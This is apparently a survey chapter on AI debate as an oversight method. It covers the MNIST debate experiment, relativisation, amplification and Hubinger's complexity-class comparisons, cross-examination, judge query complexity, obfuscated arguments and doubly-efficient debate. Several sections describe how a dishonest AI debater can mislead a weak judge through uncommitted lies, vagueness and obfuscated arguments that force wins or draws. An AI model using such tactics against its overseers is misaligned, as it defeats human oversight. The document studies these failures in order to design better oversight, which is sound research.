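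| Pixels revealed | Judge with random pixels | Debate, liar free to change digit | Debate, liar committed to a digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The percentages for debate are the share of games that the honest player won. In the committed version, Irving and colleagues played a separate game for each of the nine possible lies and counted the image as a win for the liar if any of them succeeded. The honest player therefore had to beat every wrong digit, which makes the comparison with random pixels stricter than it may look. Commitment made a large difference. A liar who doesn't have to name a digit can wait to see which pixels are revealed and then choose whatever digit they resemble.

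The successful lies mostly involved the digits 8 and 9. Irving and colleagues attribute this to the rule that players could reveal only nonzero pixels, which kept the honest player from showing that a digit was not an 8 by pointing to an empty spot where an 8 has ink. An honest player can therefore lose because the protocol doesn't allow the move that would expose the lie.

The experiment shows that an informed opponent can make a weak judge more accurate. It provides little evidence about language or human judges, and the players could search for good moves by consulting the judge. Irving and colleagues also played an informal version with people, in which a judge who couldn't see a picture had to decide whether it showed a cat or a dog. The debaters could say anything, but each could reveal only one pixel. The researchers found that lying was extremely difficult, and left formal tests to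 later work.

### Human judgement as a black box

In the theorem, theorists can choose the judge's program to suit the problem. A developer who relies on people can only query human judgement as an oracle, because nobody can write it down as a network of logic gates that a proof could analyse. A theorem about oversight should therefore relativise, meaning that it should still hold when the judge and the debaters can all query the same oracle, whatever that oracle is.

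The debate theorem relativises. Suppose that the formula at the end of the game includes the question "would an expert accept this clause?", which an oracle O can answer. The debaters choose their values as before, and the judge asks the oracle the resulting question. The program that finds the winner by trying every line of play can also query the oracle. Two debaters can therefore decide everything in PSPACEᴼ, whatever O is.

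The corresponding theorem for a single prover, IP = PSPACE (IP stands for interactive proof), does not relativise. Its proof translates logic into arithmetic. With 1 for true and 0 for false, "x and y" becomes xy, "not x" becomes 1 − x, and "x or y" becomes x + y − xy. These expressions agree with logic when the variables are 0 or 1, but they can also be evaluated at other numbers, which gives the verifier many more places to test the prover.

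For example, suppose that a prover claims that three of the four settings of x and y make "x or y" true, which is correct. The verifier does all arithmetic modulo 101, meaning that it keeps only the remainder after division by 101:

1. The prover adds up the expression for y = 0 and y = 1 and sends the result, x + 1. At x = 0 and x = 1 this has the values 1 and 2, and the verifier checks that they add up to 3.
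2. The verifier picks a random value for x, say 37. The prover's expression gives 38.
3. The prover sends the original expression with x set to 37, which is 37 − 36y. At y = 0 and y = 1 this has the values 37 and 1, and the verifier checks that they add up to 38.
4. The verifier picks a random value for y, say 5, and calculates x + y − xy for itself. Both this and the prover's last expression give 59, so the verifier accepts.

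A prover who claimed that the number was four would have to send a false expression in step 1, since the true one adds up to three. The verifier accepts only expressions that describe straight lines, and two different lines meet in at most one point. The false line therefore gives the wrong value for at least 100 of the 101 possible choices of x, and each of these leaves the prover with another false claim to defend in step 3. The probability that the verifier fails to catch the prover in either round is at most 2 in 101, and the verifier can make it as small as it likes by using a larger prime. Quantified formulas require extra steps to keep the expressions manageable, but the principle is the same.

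With an oracle, the method fails at step 4, where the verifier has to evaluate the formula at x = 37 and y = 5, because oracles accept only strings of zeros and ones. An expert can judge a contract with a certain clause (1) or without it (0), but 37 doesn't correspond to any contract the expert could read. The verifier could try to fill in the missing values by fitting a polynomial to the oracle's answers, but each new value would in general depend on the answers to all 2ⁿ possible questions. The verifier can't ask that many questions, and the prover might misreport the answers. For a random oracle O, theorists have proved that, with probability one, a verifier with a single prover can't verify every problem in PSPACEᴼ.

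A second, competing prover makes the arithmetic unnecessary. The verifier needed random points to catch a lie that it couldn't locate. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to find the lie and point it out, so the judge only has to make an ordinary query to the oracle.

Irving concludes from this comparison, as a heuristic, that a result about interactive proofs must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. He has no exact definition of a non-relativising result, and he accepts that someone may find a useful exception, which he would welcome because non-relativising methods are often more powerful. He limits the heuristic to "messy" settings where something like a person does the verifying, so other techniques may work when the verifier is a formal program. He also treats relativising as only a necessary condition. Giving everyone the same oracle represents human intuition and its limits,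 but representing the limits of the machines' intuition requires a second oracle.

### Amplification, market making and cross-examination

Irving and colleagues came across debate while studying iterated amplification, a scheme that Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) presented in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. A person who can't answer a hard question splits it into easier ones, a model answers those, and the person combines the answers. The developer then trains the model on the combined answer so that it can help with harder questions in the next round. Christiano and colleagues showed that a model could learn complex behaviour this way on algorithmic tasks, without an external reward. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Evan Hubinger (2020) writes Amp(M) for the procedure in which a human answers a question with access to the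 model M. The simplest version, imitative amplification, repeatedly trains M to imitate Amp(M).

Amplification requires the human to find useful subquestions, while in debate an opponent finds them, which can reduce the number of steps. To pick the best of 1,024 holiday destinations by comparing two at a time, amplification needs ten levels of subquestions. A debate needs two statements, because Alice names a destination and Bob names a better one if there is one.

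In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020), Hubinger compared such schemes by the classes they can reach. He assumed that the human is a polynomial-time program and can consult the models during training, and that training produces a perfectly optimal model of whatever strength the task requires. A scheme reaches a class if, for every problem in the class, the human has a strategy that makes every optimal model answer correctly. The list below follows his revision in *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (July 2020). EXP contains the problems that a program can decide in exponential time, and lies between PSPACE and NEXP. R contains every problem that some program can decide, however long it takes.

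| Class | Schemes that Hubinger places there |
|---|---|
| P | Imitating a human directly |
| PSPACE | Debate |
| EXP | Amplification, recursive reward modelling, market making |
| NEXP | Debate with cross-examination |
| R | Amplification and market making with pointers |

Recursive reward modelling trains one model to predict how a human, helped by earlier AI models, would score an answer, and trains another to earn high predicted scores. In Hubinger's proof, the human scores each answer by how close it is to the answer they would have given with the model's help. The best-scoring answer is then the one amplification would produce, so the two schemes reach the same complexity class.

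Market making also uses two models. One predicts what the human will conclude, and the other looks for arguments that would change the prediction. Ideally, training ends when no argument can change the prediction. That end state resembles a market in which nobody can profit from new information.

Hubinger first placed amplification in PSPACE. A reader then sketched a proof that it reaches EXP, and Hubinger confirmed the result. In the proof, the human asks questions such as "what does memory cell j contain after step i?". Each question is short, because even a step number as large as 2¹⁰⁰ takes only 31 digits to write. The human works out the answer from the model's answers to a few similar questions about step i − 1. If the model is consistent at every step, it must be right about the last one. Irving and colleagues had considered only recursion of polynomial depth, which gives PSPACE. Reaching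 EXP requires a trained model whose answers are consistent over exponentially many steps.

Pointers extend the reach to R by letting people handle objects of any size. The human passes along a reference to a large text and reads only the part needed for the current step. Irving finds results at this level amusing but thinks they shouldn't be taken literally, since real computers have limited memory.

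Cross-examination came out of experiments with people. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe work at OpenAI in late 2019 in which debaters argued over tricky physics questions, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. The researchers wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time within ten minutes. Dishonest debaters often escaped by being vague and then, when challenged, claiming to have meant whatever suited them at that point in the argument.

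The remedy was to let a debater question a copy of the opponent, taken from just after the opponent made the disputed statement. The copy doesn't know how the debate continued or what other copies have said. A dishonest debater must therefore either settle every detail in advance, which gives the opponent fixed claims to attack, or risk contradicting itself. Barnes and colleagues report that this seemed to help in practice, though their evidence comes from informal debates, mostly within the team.

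Cross-examination raises debate from PSPACE to NEXP because it lets Alice commit to a proof too long to write down. Suppose she claims that some ledger with 2¹⁰⁰ lines satisfies a list of rules, each concerning three lines. Bob picks a rule and asks three separate copies of Alice for one line each. If no valid ledger exists, any fixed set of lines breaks at least one rule, and Bob can show the judge the three lines that break it. This result relativises, unlike the older theorem that reaches NEXP with two provers who may collude but can't communicate.

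In the comments on *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, one reader used the ranking to argue against the schemes. We can't build machines that solve problems outside P, the reader argued, but these schemes would solve such problems if training reached its optimum. The reader concluded that no real model will be at the optimum, so a safety argument that assumes optimal models doesn't apply to the models we can build. Hubinger agreed with the gist but didn't think it counted against the schemes. He concluded that they also need guarantees that hold away from the optimum.

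Another commenter pointed out that complexity classes describe how effort grows with the size of a problem, whereas people have fixed limits. A person can solve a 3-SAT puzzle with a few conditions even though 3-SAT is NP-complete, but can't multiply a trillion numbers even though multiplication is in P. The commenter still saw value in the theorems, comparing them to proofs that a learning algorithm would find the best strategy with unlimited data and computing power. Practitioners trust an algorithm more when it has such a proof, even though they will never meet those conditions.

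That comparison seems fair for debate, where finding the point of disagreement is both the key step in the proof and the reason to expect debate to work in practice. It is less convincing for the higher classes, where the proofs require people to simulate a computer one memory cell at a time. Reaching a higher class also demands more of training, so it isn't a reason to prefer one scheme over another.

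### How much the judge has to read

The result DEBATE = PSPACE lets the judge do any polynomial amount of work, which could include reading a transcript of a million words. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) asked how little a judge can read and still decide correctly. They define the debate query complexity of a yes-or-no function f, written DQC(f), as the smallest number of bits the judge must inspect to decide correctly when the honest side plays well. These bits may come from the input or the transcript, which can be any length.

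Their main upper bound is DQC(f) ≤ log s + 3 for any function f computed by a circuit of s two-input logic gates, with the logarithm to base 2. In the protocol, Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob either accepts her account or names one gate whose output he claims doesn't follow from its inputs. If Alice has reported the wrong final result, at least one gate's output must be wrong in this way, because a circuit in which every gate is right gives the right result. If she has reported every gate correctly, Bob can't find an error.

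For a circuit with a million gates, Alice writes a million bits. Bob names one gate, which takes 20 bits, and the judge reads them. The judge then reads Alice's values for that gate and its two inputs, and checks the three against the rule for that type of gate. The judge reads 23 bits in total, and would read 33 for a circuit with a billion gates.

In an alternative protocol, the debaters start at the circuit's output and work down, taking turns to choose which of a gate's inputs to follow. The judge has to read one bit per level plus one bit of the original input. If the million gates were arranged in a thousand levels, the judge would read 1,001 bits.

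Theorists widely believe, but have not proved, that some problems in PSPACE have no circuits of polynomial size. For such problems, Alice couldn't write out the whole computation in a debate of manageable length. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead apply the method to the judge's computation. The debaters first hold an ordinary debate, and Alice then writes out, gate by gate, how the judge would evaluate it. Bob may challenge one gate. Because the judge runs in polynomial time, the judge's circuit has polynomial size, and the logarithm of that size is at most a constant multiple of log n for an input of n bits.

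The converse also holds. A judge who reads O(log n) bits can reach only polynomially many positions in the transcript, whatever those bits turn out to be, so the rest of the transcript can be cut. A table of polynomial size can then describe what the judge does in each case. The functions that debate can decide with O(log n) inspected bits are therefore exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class is PSPACE with a polynomially long piece of advice, here the table, that depends on the length of the input but not on its content.

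The judge can't do much better than this. If a judge makes ℓ yes-or-no readings, and each can depend on the earlier ones, there are fewer than 2^ℓ places the judge might inspect across all possible runs. A function that depends on every bit of a million-bit input thus requires about 20 readings. Letting the judge toss coins and err up to a third of the time lowers the minimum by at most three. Raising the lower bound would be hard, because a proof that some function in NP needs at least log n + 6 readings would also show that every circuit for it has at least 8n gates. The best explicit bound that the paper cites is about 5n.

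Of the four budgets, this result is very strong on the judge's time but less informative about the number of human judgements. Of the 23 bits in the example, 20 are an address and three are the content to be judged. Checking three bits against the rule for an AND gate takes no understanding, while deciding whether a clause follows from two others may require reading all three carefully. The compression also requires Alice to write out the judge's reasoning gate by gate, which nobody can do for a human. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list opaque judges and queries about human values as open problems.

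### The cost of playing well

All these theorems assume debaters who can find the best move however much computation it takes. The prime-counting game shows how much that can be. For numbers of up to 200 bits, the judge only has to follow 200 rounds of addition and test whether one number is prime. But an honest Alice has to know the correct count before the debate begins, and the fastest method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2¹⁰⁰ steps. A machine that performed 10¹⁸ steps a second would need about 40,000 years.

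Irving and colleagues called these results analogies and did not expect practical machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE. They took the theorem to mean that the judge need not be the bottleneck, so the limit would be the strength of the models and the ability to train them. They also knew of no theory that explained why self-play should settle at the best strategy. For example, two debaters might both become honest and then forget how to expose lies because they never meet any. One of them could then go back to lying and win for a while.

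Debaters with limited computing power can also reach a position where both know that an argument contains a flaw but neither can find it. The theorems rule this out by assuming that debaters have unlimited computation. In the 200-bit example, an honest Alice who can't do the calculation has to guess or admit that she doesn't know. Irving and colleagues suggest that the judge reward her for admitting it, provided she can show that the question is too hard to settle within the debate. AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, is studying when oversight schemes have desirable equilibria and how to bound their error.

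## Obfuscated arguments: easy questions broken into hard ones

During the OpenAI physics debates of late 2019, Beth Barnes played both sides of a question about two pipes that squirt water. She believed that without friction both streams must reach equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. She argued the other side from Bernoulli's principle, that faster flow means lower pressure at the same height. This seemed to give one pipe a higher pressure and therefore a longer reach. Barnes and colleagues report that the honest side was fairly sure this was wrong but couldn't point to the mistake.

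A judge might find the perpetual motion argument more convincing, but the researchers didn't want to depend on that, because the judge would have to weigh two large arguments against each other. They wanted each debate to come down to one small claim, which they thought was more likely to work in subjects the judge doesn't understand.

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano named the problem and described it more exactly. An obfuscated argument supports a false conclusion and is invalid because of a few flawed steps. It is so large that a simple search is unlikely to find any of them, and neither debater knows where they are. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, often for an independent reason such as the impossibility of perpetual motion. The honest debater's best reply is that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

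Cross-examination is little help against such an argument. The dishonest debater doesn't know which step is false either, so every copy can give the same answers.

An honest argument can lead to much the same exchange. Suppose a true conclusion rests on a long argument that needs every one of its steps. A dishonest opponent can say that there must be an error somewhere, but that finding it would take too much computation. In both debates, the judge sees a long argument that one side calls sound and the other calls flawed. Any step the judge checks will be correct in the honest argument and almost always correct in the obfuscated one.

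No rule for unresolved debates solves this problem. If the judge accepts every argument in which the opponent fails to show a flaw, obfuscated arguments win. If the judge rejects them all, a dishonest opponent can defeat any long honest argument by claiming that it contains a hidden error. Calling a draw doesn't solve the problem either. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes obfuscation as a way for a dishonest debater to force a draw. Barnes told Filan (2021) on his podcast that forced draws worried her as much as dishonest wins, because debates that always end in a draw are useless.

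### The RSA-2048 example

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the structure with a debate about whether RSA-2048 has any factors besides 1 and itself. RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes, is hard to factor.

This question is easy because a test can show that a number is composite, meaning not prime, without finding a factor. A simple test uses Fermat's theorem that 2ᵖ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any odd prime p. Dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 leaves a remainder of 64, so 91 can't be prime, but the calculation doesn't reveal its factors, 7 and 13. Some composite numbers pass this test, but a refinement called the Miller-Rabin test catches them with high probability.

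The honest debater runs such a test on RSA-2048, reports that the number is composite, and gives a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks a number X and makes two claims:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor above X.

A composite number always has a factor no larger than its square root, so the debaters can ignore everything above that. RSA-2048 has exactly one prime factor in the remaining range, so one of the two claims is false.

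To make progress, the honest debater has to name the false claim. If it could always do this, it could factor RSA-2048. The dishonest debater would keep splitting the disputed range in two, the honest debater would keep naming the half that contains the factor, and after at most 1,024 rounds the only number left would be a factor. A debater who has to guess has about a 1 in 10³⁰⁸ chance of being right in every round. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives a version with more than two intervals at each level, which shortens the debate but makes the false claim no easier to identify.

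The dishonest debater can give the same reply to the honest proof, claiming that one of its steps is wrong without saying which. If both sides keep expanding their arguments, each argument ends in a small claim that one debater calls certain and the other calls very probably true.

Barnes and Christiano don't believe that this example would defeat debate in practice, because the two arguments look so different. The honest debater might persuade the judge that an error in the proof would be much easier to find than a factor of some 300 digits. The opponent's failure to find an error would then be good evidence for the proof, while the honest debater's failure to find a factor would mean little. Barnes made a similar point in conversation with Filan, noting that the proof isn't very long. This defence requires the judge to know roughly how hard errors are to find. That isn't always clear, even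 in mathematics. Barnes and Christiano note that people have believed some incorrect proofs for years.

### How many checks it takes

If nobody can point to the flaw, the judge can only check steps at random. Suppose that an argument has 1,000 steps and that one wrong step makes it invalid. If exactly one is wrong, checking k different steps finds it with probability k/1,000, so a 95 per cent chance takes 950 checks. The number falls quickly as the flaws become more common:

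| Flawed steps among 1,000 | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 950 |
| 10 | 258 |
| 100 | 29 |

In the last row, each check has a probability of about 0.9 of missing the flawed steps, so the probability that 29 checks all miss is about 0.9²⁹, or just under 5 per cent. The number of checks needed here depends much more on the share of flawed steps than on the size of the argument. If a tenth of the steps in a million-step argument are flawed, 29 checks are still enough, but if only one step is flawed, the judge needs 950,000 checks for about the same 95 per cent chance of finding a flaw.

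A recursive debate checks even less, because it follows one path and ends at one step. If the honest debater has to choose the path at random, the dishonest debater wins 999 debates in 1,000. An honest argument for a true claim would win all 1,000, so the two strategies earn almost the same reward in training. If each path were chosen independently, it would take about 3,000 debates to have a 95 per cent chance of hitting the flaw, because some paths would end at the same step.

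The counting game from the previous section has this weakness when the debaters can count short ranges exactly but have to estimate long ones. Suppose a claimed total is too high by 8 and the debaters can check only ranges 1/8,192 as long as the whole. If the excess is spread evenly, the honest debater has no reason to dispute one half rather than the other, and each choice leaves behind about half of the remaining excess. After three rounds the excess is down to 1. The honest debater then has to guess correctly ten more times, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024. More generally, Barnes and colleagues say the honest debater will probably find nothing if the number of rounds is much larger than the base-2 logarithm of the number of errors.

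Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if random search would expose it if it were wrong. The argument must be either small enough for the search to find a single flaw or robust enough that only many flaws could overturn it. Robustness can vary greatly between arguments of the same size. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that is true if most of the published papers support it. If 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single incorrect paper can overturn it, whereas a two-thirds majority can survive many.

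If a developer can run enough random checks, the debate becomes unnecessary, because both sides could write out their arguments in full and a model trained to imitate human checkers could go through them. Barnes and Christiano think debate may still help people verify arguments too large to check unaided, but those arguments may have to be small compared with the computation used in training.

### The physics debates

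The evidence that such arguments also arise in ordinary language comes from debates the OpenAI team ran between people. The debaters were researchers and contractors who knew more physics than the judges. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that require careful understanding but little calculation.

The team at first planned to recruit judges from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and also tried a similar service called Positly. Some workers paid little attention or reasoned poorly, so the researchers added a screening test. They accepted people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly but got at least one easy physics problem wrong, which gave them careful judges who would still find the debates difficult.

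In free-text debates, even very capable and motivated judges who spent about an hour didn't reliably pick the right answer, so the researchers imposed a structure. Under the rules that Barnes and colleagues published, each debater states a position and supports it with two to four claims, all within 250 characters. The debaters then object to parts of each other's arguments. The next round is only about one of the disputed objections, and the judge decides the whole debate on the final round.

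A later version of the rules deducted a small part of a debater's score for choosing which claim to pursue. An honest debater who knew where the flaw was could lose points for several rounds, then win them back by exposing it. A dishonest debater attacking a sound argument would keep losing points and find nothing. The rule works only if the honest debater knows where to look, because otherwise the honest debater also loses points without finding the flaw. Barnes told Filan that she thought changes to the rules had fixed several problems, including ambiguity, but that obfuscated arguments needed a completely different approach.

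Barnes and Christiano drew several obfuscated arguments as trees, where each claim rests on the subclaims below it. The arguments were about physics questions involving an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. At the early branches it was unclear which half of the tree contained the mistake, and they saw no easier way to find it than to examine every node. As far as they could tell, someone could construct such an argument for every physics question they had been studying.

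Honest arguments also grew large. The partial trees Barnes and Christiano drew for comparison already had around 30 nodes each, with less than half of the tree expanded. In an honest argument about three icebergs, only one branch had reached a leaf, a claim simple enough to judge directly, after more than 20 nodes.

The judge also had to make very fine distinctions at the leaves. In the honest trees, the largest disagreement at a leaf was between probabilities of about 100 per cent and 96 per cent. The judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident to favour the honest debater, a requirement that Barnes and Christiano call probably unreasonable. Two debaters can nearly agree about every step and still disagree about the conclusion, because the probabilities of independent steps multiply. If an argument needs 30 such steps and each has a 96 per cent chance of being right, the chance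 that all of them are right is only 29 per cent. At 99 per cent per step, it is 74 per cent.

Rewarding debaters only for winning makes the problem worse. Suppose a claim has a 98 per cent chance of being true. If the honest debater states that figure and the dishonest one states 99.99 per cent, the dishonest answer looks better 98 times out of 100. The researchers responded with a scoring rule that penalises confident errors so heavily that the accurate figure scores higher on average. But the penalty applies only when the judge reaches a false step, which rarely happens in an obfuscated argument.

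The physics debates are weaker evidence than later descriptions may suggest. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* cites them as showing that obfuscation emerged naturally, and infers that some debates are likely to end up obfuscated. Barnes was more cautious when she spoke to Filan in 2021. She was pessimistic about the problem, but said the team had not robustly shown by experiment that a debater can obfuscate in this way. They had come up with a number of obfuscated arguments, looked them over and found them convincing. When a reader of *Debate update* asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, the reply was "Not systematically". It added that people may not be naturally good at this strategy even if AI models can learn it, which is a question for experiments with language models.

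### Looking for a distinguishing mark

The judge could reject obfuscated arguments without finding the flaw if they had some feature that honest arguments lacked. Obfuscated arguments are long and conjunctive, meaning that the conclusion depends on every step, but the honest physics arguments were also long and fairly conjunctive, since an error in any of many nodes could have undermined them. A judge who rejected arguments for these features would often reject the truth as well.

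Barnes and Christiano also considered testing whether an argument matches how the debater came to believe its conclusion. A dishonest debater fails this test because it doesn't believe the conclusion, but honest debaters often fail it too. A physicist may see an answer at once by using a trick or an intuition that a layperson has no reason to trust. To persuade the judge, the physicist has to justify the intuition or set out a long derivation that played no part in finding the answer.

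An expert may still feel that something is wrong with an argument. Barnes said that in mechanics she might be suspicious of someone who avoided an argument from energy, since energy arguments are usually simpler, but that in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like. Most judges would have the same problem with any subject they don't know, so the expert's suspicion helps only if the expert can explain it to them.

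A reader of *Debate update* suggested that the honest debater could start a second debate about whether the opponent's argument is of the suspicious kind. The reply described this as the obvious next step but expressed doubt that it would work. An expert's sense that one approach is cleaner than another may come from having solved many problems, and debate is poorly suited to checking that kind of knowledge.

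In the RSA example, the honest debater has a better reason to offer because the judge can learn that factoring is hard. Barnes and Christiano therefore exclude cases where the honest debater can convince the judge that the opponent would have found a flaw if there were one. In the remaining cases, that claim may be false, or the honest debater may not know whether it is true. The debater may also know that it is true but be unable to convey why, for example because it relies on an intuition formed from many examples.

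### Why the limit is MA

The PSPACE theorem of Irving and colleagues and its extension to NEXP assume debaters with unlimited computation. The researchers had hoped that real models could make up for their limited computation by compactly representing problems that would take exponentially many steps to explain in human terms. Debate would then let a person examine only the parts in dispute.

Barnes and Christiano came to think this was too optimistic. In their analysis, if the debaters are in P, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA.

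The limit follows from the sampling problem. An honest debater who can't locate a flaw can do no better than choose steps at random, and a randomised checker can do that without an opponent. That leaves one written argument and a randomised checker, which is the setup that defines the complexity class MA.

A reader proposed that both debaters write their full arguments in advance and then quote from each other's text. The honest debater could quote an unsupported passage and challenge the opponent to support it. According to the reply, this would work and is close to how debate would probably run in practice. But debaters that run in polynomial time can write only polynomial-length arguments, so the method reaches MA but not PSPACE.

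Barnes and Christiano present the limit as an analogy, without a formal proof. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) gives a related formal result for a model in which the prover starts with a proof that the opponent hasn't seen. If the honest opponent is efficient, the debate can be replaced by a single-prover protocol with the same guarantees, even when all parties can query an oracle. Intuitively, the judge can run an efficient opponent's program itself, so it doesn't need a separate opponent.

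The limit is on which conclusions the judge can trust, not on how many human judgements it takes to reach them, so debate may still save human effort within MA, as some later protocols do. How much the limit matters depends on how many important decisions have a justification short enough to write out. Barnes and Christiano believe that many don't. Experts are often right to be 90 per cent confident of an answer even when they couldn't, in a reasonable time, write out a step-by-step argument that justifies this confidence to a layperson. Their concepts make the reasoning much shorter, and they may trust those concepts because of long experience.

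An AI model could be in the same position. Barnes gave Filan the example of a model that relies on a rule of thumb because it worked well throughout training. To defend the rule, the model could state how well the rule worked on each half of the training data and invite the opponent to dispute either figure. But an efficient model won't have kept a record of every case, so neither debater can tell which figure is wrong, just as neither can tell which half of an estimated count contains the error.

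Barnes and Christiano saw two ways forward. Researchers could identify a restricted class of arguments in which debaters reliably find flaws, or find grounds for trusting what a model has learned from data without debating each case. Prover-estimator debate, a later protocol, tries to make obfuscation a losing strategy by changing the rules. According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), researchers were still studying whether and how debate can avoid the problem.

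### The same failure in amplification

Obfuscation can occur without an opponent. Barnes told Filan that debate and iterated amplification are two ways of using the same tree of questions and subquestions. Debate follows one path down the tree, while amplification trains a model to imitate the whole tree. The discussion of *Debate update* identifies the equivalent failure in amplification as a decomposition that includes questions the model can't answer.

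Suppose a person uses amplification to find out whether RSA-2048 is prime. The person divides the numbers up to its square root into 1,000 intervals and asks the model whether each one contains a factor. The model can't find the factor, so it answers no every time, and 999 of its 1,000 answers are correct. The person combines them and wrongly concludes that RSA-2048 is prime. The next round of training then teaches the model to repeat that conclusion.

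Here the person could have asked for a primality test, which breaks the question into steps that the model can carry out. Most questions have no such well-known alternative, and a person who receives a full set of confident answers may not realise that one of them was a guess. According to the same discussion, people can't always tell a tree with an obfuscated decomposition and a wrong answer from one with a good decomposition and a right answer unless they unpack the entire tree, which amplification was supposed to make unnecessary.

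## Debate that an efficient honest debater can win

An obfuscated argument succeeds because it contains steps that neither debater can check. One remedy is to allow only arguments whose steps are all small enough that a person can judge them and a debater can predict that judgement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues built their 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate around this restriction. "Doubly efficient" means that the honest debater runs in polynomial time and that the judge does far less work than the debaters. The dishonest debater may use any amount of computation.

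In this model, a procedure M, such as a list of instructions for reviewing a contract, takes T steps, some of which are questions to people. The debaters carry out M, using what they learned in training to predict what people would say at each question. Only the judge consults a human rater. The debaters' predictions take computing time but no human time, so a debate needs only as many human answers as the judge requests.

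### One disputed step

The protocol is simplest if people always give the same answer to the same question. Alice claims that M outputs yes, and Bob disagrees:

1. Alice writes out all T steps, with a predicted answer wherever M asks a person something.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong, and the earlier entries that it depends on.
3. The judge reads only that step and those entries. The judge checks the step, asking a person at most one question, and Alice wins if it is correct.

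This works for the same reason as the debate in which Alice writes out every gate of a circuit. A correct record survives any challenge, and a record with a false result contains at least one wrong step. Bob finds a wrong step by running M himself and comparing the two records. The first entry where they differ must be wrong, because everything it depends on matches the correct run. Finding the flaw therefore takes about as much work as running M.

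The contract review from the discussion of budgets has 50,000 steps, each of which a person can judge in five seconds. Checking one contract takes up to 50,000 human judgements without debate and one with it. For 10,000 training contracts, the total is up to 500 million judgements without debate and 10,000 with it.

| Steps in M | Human time without debate | Human time with debate | Honest debater's work (T log₂ T) |
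|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.4 hours | 5 seconds | 10,000 |
| 50,000 | 69 hours | 5 seconds | 780,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,389 hours | 5 seconds | 20 million |

The theorem gives these quantities up to constant factors, which O(…) leaves out. Each honest debater needs O(T log T) time. The judge needs O(l log T) time, where l is the length of a question to a person, and asks O(1) such questions, a number that doesn't grow with T. The factor log T appears because writing down a position among T steps takes about log T bits.

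Brown-Cohen and colleagues class this protocol as debate with cross-examination because, under their definition, the judge can read selected parts of the record. They also prove a version without cross-examination, which uses the halving method from the PSPACE theorem. In that version the judge has to read about log T complete memory states, which takes O(S log T) time if the memory has size S. For a contract review of 50,000 steps, that means about 16 states, and each might include the whole contract.

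In both versions the honest debater always wins, even against an opponent with unlimited computation. Irving and colleagues had treated whether lying is harder than refuting a lie as an empirical question. The theorem answers it in favour of honesty for procedures that the honest debater can carry out in full.

### When people disagree

Real people don't all give the same answer, so the paper's main theorem assigns each question a fixed probability of a yes. M now has to reach the right output with probability above 2/3. At each question, Alice states the probability of a yes, and the debaters draw the answer together. Each gets a random number between 0 and 1 from a separate copy of the other, and they add the two numbers and keep only the fractional part. If Alice's probability is 0.75 and the numbers are 0.62 and 0.81, the sum is 1.43 and the result is 0.43, so Alice records a yes because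 0.43 is below 0.75.

The result is uniformly random as long as one of the two numbers is, so neither debater can control it alone. This prevents the problem in the earlier example, where Alice reported 100 heads in a row, because here she states a probability of one half for each toss and cannot choose the outcome.

Bob can stop the debate at any step and claim that Alice's probability is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a researcher who wants a statistical summary of the studies on caffeine and learning in college students. The instructions exclude any study with a clear methodological flaw. Alice states that a person would see such a flaw in one study with probability 3/4, and Bob objects. The judge then asks many raters whether they see one. Alice wins if the share who do is close enough to 3/4, and otherwise Bob wins.

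Errors too small for the judge to notice can still add up over T steps, so the theorem needs a limit on how sensitive M is. M is K-Lipschitz if changing the probability of each answer by at most δ changes the probability that M outputs yes by less than Kδ. If M picks one of 1,000 questions at random and outputs the answer, K is about 1. If M outputs yes only when all 1,000 answers are yes, K is much larger. When each answer is yes 99.99 per cent of the time, M outputs yes in 90 per cent of runs, but when that rate drops to 99.9 per cent, M outputs yes in only 37 per cent of runs.

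For a K-Lipschitz procedure, each honest debater needs O(K²T log T) time. The judge needs O(K² + l log T) time and O(K²) human answers. The debater on the right side wins with probability at least 3/5, so the majority result of about 65 debates is right 95 per cent of the time.

K can be as large as T, and the protocol saves human answers only if K is well below √T. This is a problem for the contract example, because K is large when a single bad clause makes the whole contract fail. Redundancy can fix this where people clearly favour one answer. Suppose nine people in ten would answer yes to each of the 1,000 questions, and M asks 21 people each time and takes the majority answer. If the share falls from 90 to 89 per cent, the probability that M outputs yes changes by only about 0.2 percentage points. The record then contains 21 times as many answers.

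The constants are large even when K is small. The published protocol sets d = 150K (rounded up) and has the judge collect 192d² log 100 answers to the disputed question. With K = 1 that is almost 20 million answers, and Alice's figure has to be within 1/600 of the result. In the caffeine example, she would lose if 74 per cent of raters saw a flaw instead of 75 per cent. Running M once takes at most T human answers, so a debate on these terms saves no human answers unless M has more than 20 million steps. Sharper statistics would reduce the number of answers needed, but by the usual formula for opinion polls, it still takes about 2.4 million to estimate a probability near one half to within 1/1,200, the accuracy that the proof uses, with 99 per cent confidence.

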